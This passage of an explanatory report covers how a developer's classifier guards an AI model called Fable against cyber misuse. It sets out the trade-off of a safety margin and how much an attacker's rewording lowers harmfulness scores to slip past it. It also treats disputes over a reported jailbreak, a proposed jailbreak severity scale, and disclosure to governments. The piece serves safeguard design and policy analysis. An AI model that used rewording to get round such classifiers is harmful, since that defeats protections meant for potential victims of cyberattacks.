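| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can tell who is authorised |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or fixing a known flaw | Allow, apart from false alarms |

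The safety margin is the set of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic moves the boundary towards the harmless side, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Fable had a larger margin at launch than any earlier Claude model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request by how harmful it looks and blocks any request that scores above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker rewords harmful requests to lower their scores.

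| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed, no attack | Missed after scores drop by 1.5 | Missed after scores drop by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no margin) | 0.1% | 15.9% | 69.1% | 97.7% |
| 2 (small margin) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| 1 (large margin) | 15.9% | 0.1% | 6.7% | 50.0% |

The large margin works well against the weaker attack, but it still misses half of the harmful requests after the stronger one and blocks nearly one harmless request in six. Real scores are unlikely to follow such neat curves, but a real classifier faces the same trade-off. Anthropic can also change the boundary later. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests than at launch.

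The margin also affects how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unblock requests inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It considers all the Fable jailbreaks reported by 30 June to be minor.

That label is open to dispute for Amazon's finding. Anthropic classes finding flaws as low-risk when other models can find them too, but it classes developing exploits as high-risk regardless of what other models can do. The code that demonstrated one exploit therefore seems to fall outside the margin by Anthropic's own definitions, although every other model the company tested could produce it.

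### A scale for jailbreaks

On 12 June neither side could point to an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Ordinary software flaws have one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but CERT/CC had given adversarial perturbations no usable rating. After the dispute Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four points:

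- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Otherwise scorers may raise the provisional level, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

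Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, illustrates the first point. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. The same output today would score zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would also offer little or no capability gain, since other models could do everything in the report. Anthropic made this argument on 12 June, and the scale now makes it the condition that comes before all others. Its origin does not make the argument wrong, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing from the jailbreak, and a government that wants to prevent harm should care about what the jailbreak adds.

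However, the baseline includes other AI models, so it can become too generous as they improve. If several companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can already do with the others, and each company can give jailbreaks of its own model a low score. Attackers can then do more harm than before even though no single jailbreak looks serious. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, so someone also has to track what attackers can do with all the available models.

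It is also unclear who should assign the score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience of testing models for many developers. He reports that developers listen but dispute severity, set their own timetables for repairs and do not guarantee action. A common scale lets testers and developers discuss severity in the same terms, but a developer could still give its own model's jailbreak a low score.

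The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system similar to CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easily an attacker could deploy them.

### A warning, a finding and evidence of harm

Anthropic warned publicly at launch that some attack would eventually succeed. Officials could not judge from this warning whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because they also needed to know how much harm an attacker could do after getting through. One official later cited the warning as proof that Anthropic had released Fable knowing what could happen. But the same warning is true of every model, so if any successful attack showed that a release was a mistake, no company could release a model.

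Anthropic learned from Amazon's report that a particular technique worked on Fable. That was enough for Anthropic to build a classifier against the technique, and a good reason to tell the company privately first. The report did not establish how dangerous the technique was.

To judge the danger, testers had to give the same tasks to other models and see whether Fable's answers went beyond theirs. Anthropic had begun this by 12 June but did not publish the list of models until 30 June, after more than two weeks without Fable. The comparison shows that other models could match what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it does not rule out that the same technique could have produced more. To rule that out, testers would have to apply the technique as thoroughly as possible to harder tasks that other models fail.

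The public could check little of this because the government had not published its order or its evidence, and most of the technical detail came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the finding was minor. Just Security called on the Commerce Department to explain what the threat was, what a company had to do to remove it and whether other models were likely to have the same problem. Those answers would have let other developers test their models without learning the technique.

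The episode may also affect what companies tell governments. Ma reported a warning from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that AI developers might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with officials because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. Anthropic, however, promised in its announcement of 30 June to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials when it finds a significant jailbreak. It also opened a programme through which outside researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable. These commitments are voluntary, and the company called for regulation that would apply the same rules to every developer of such models.
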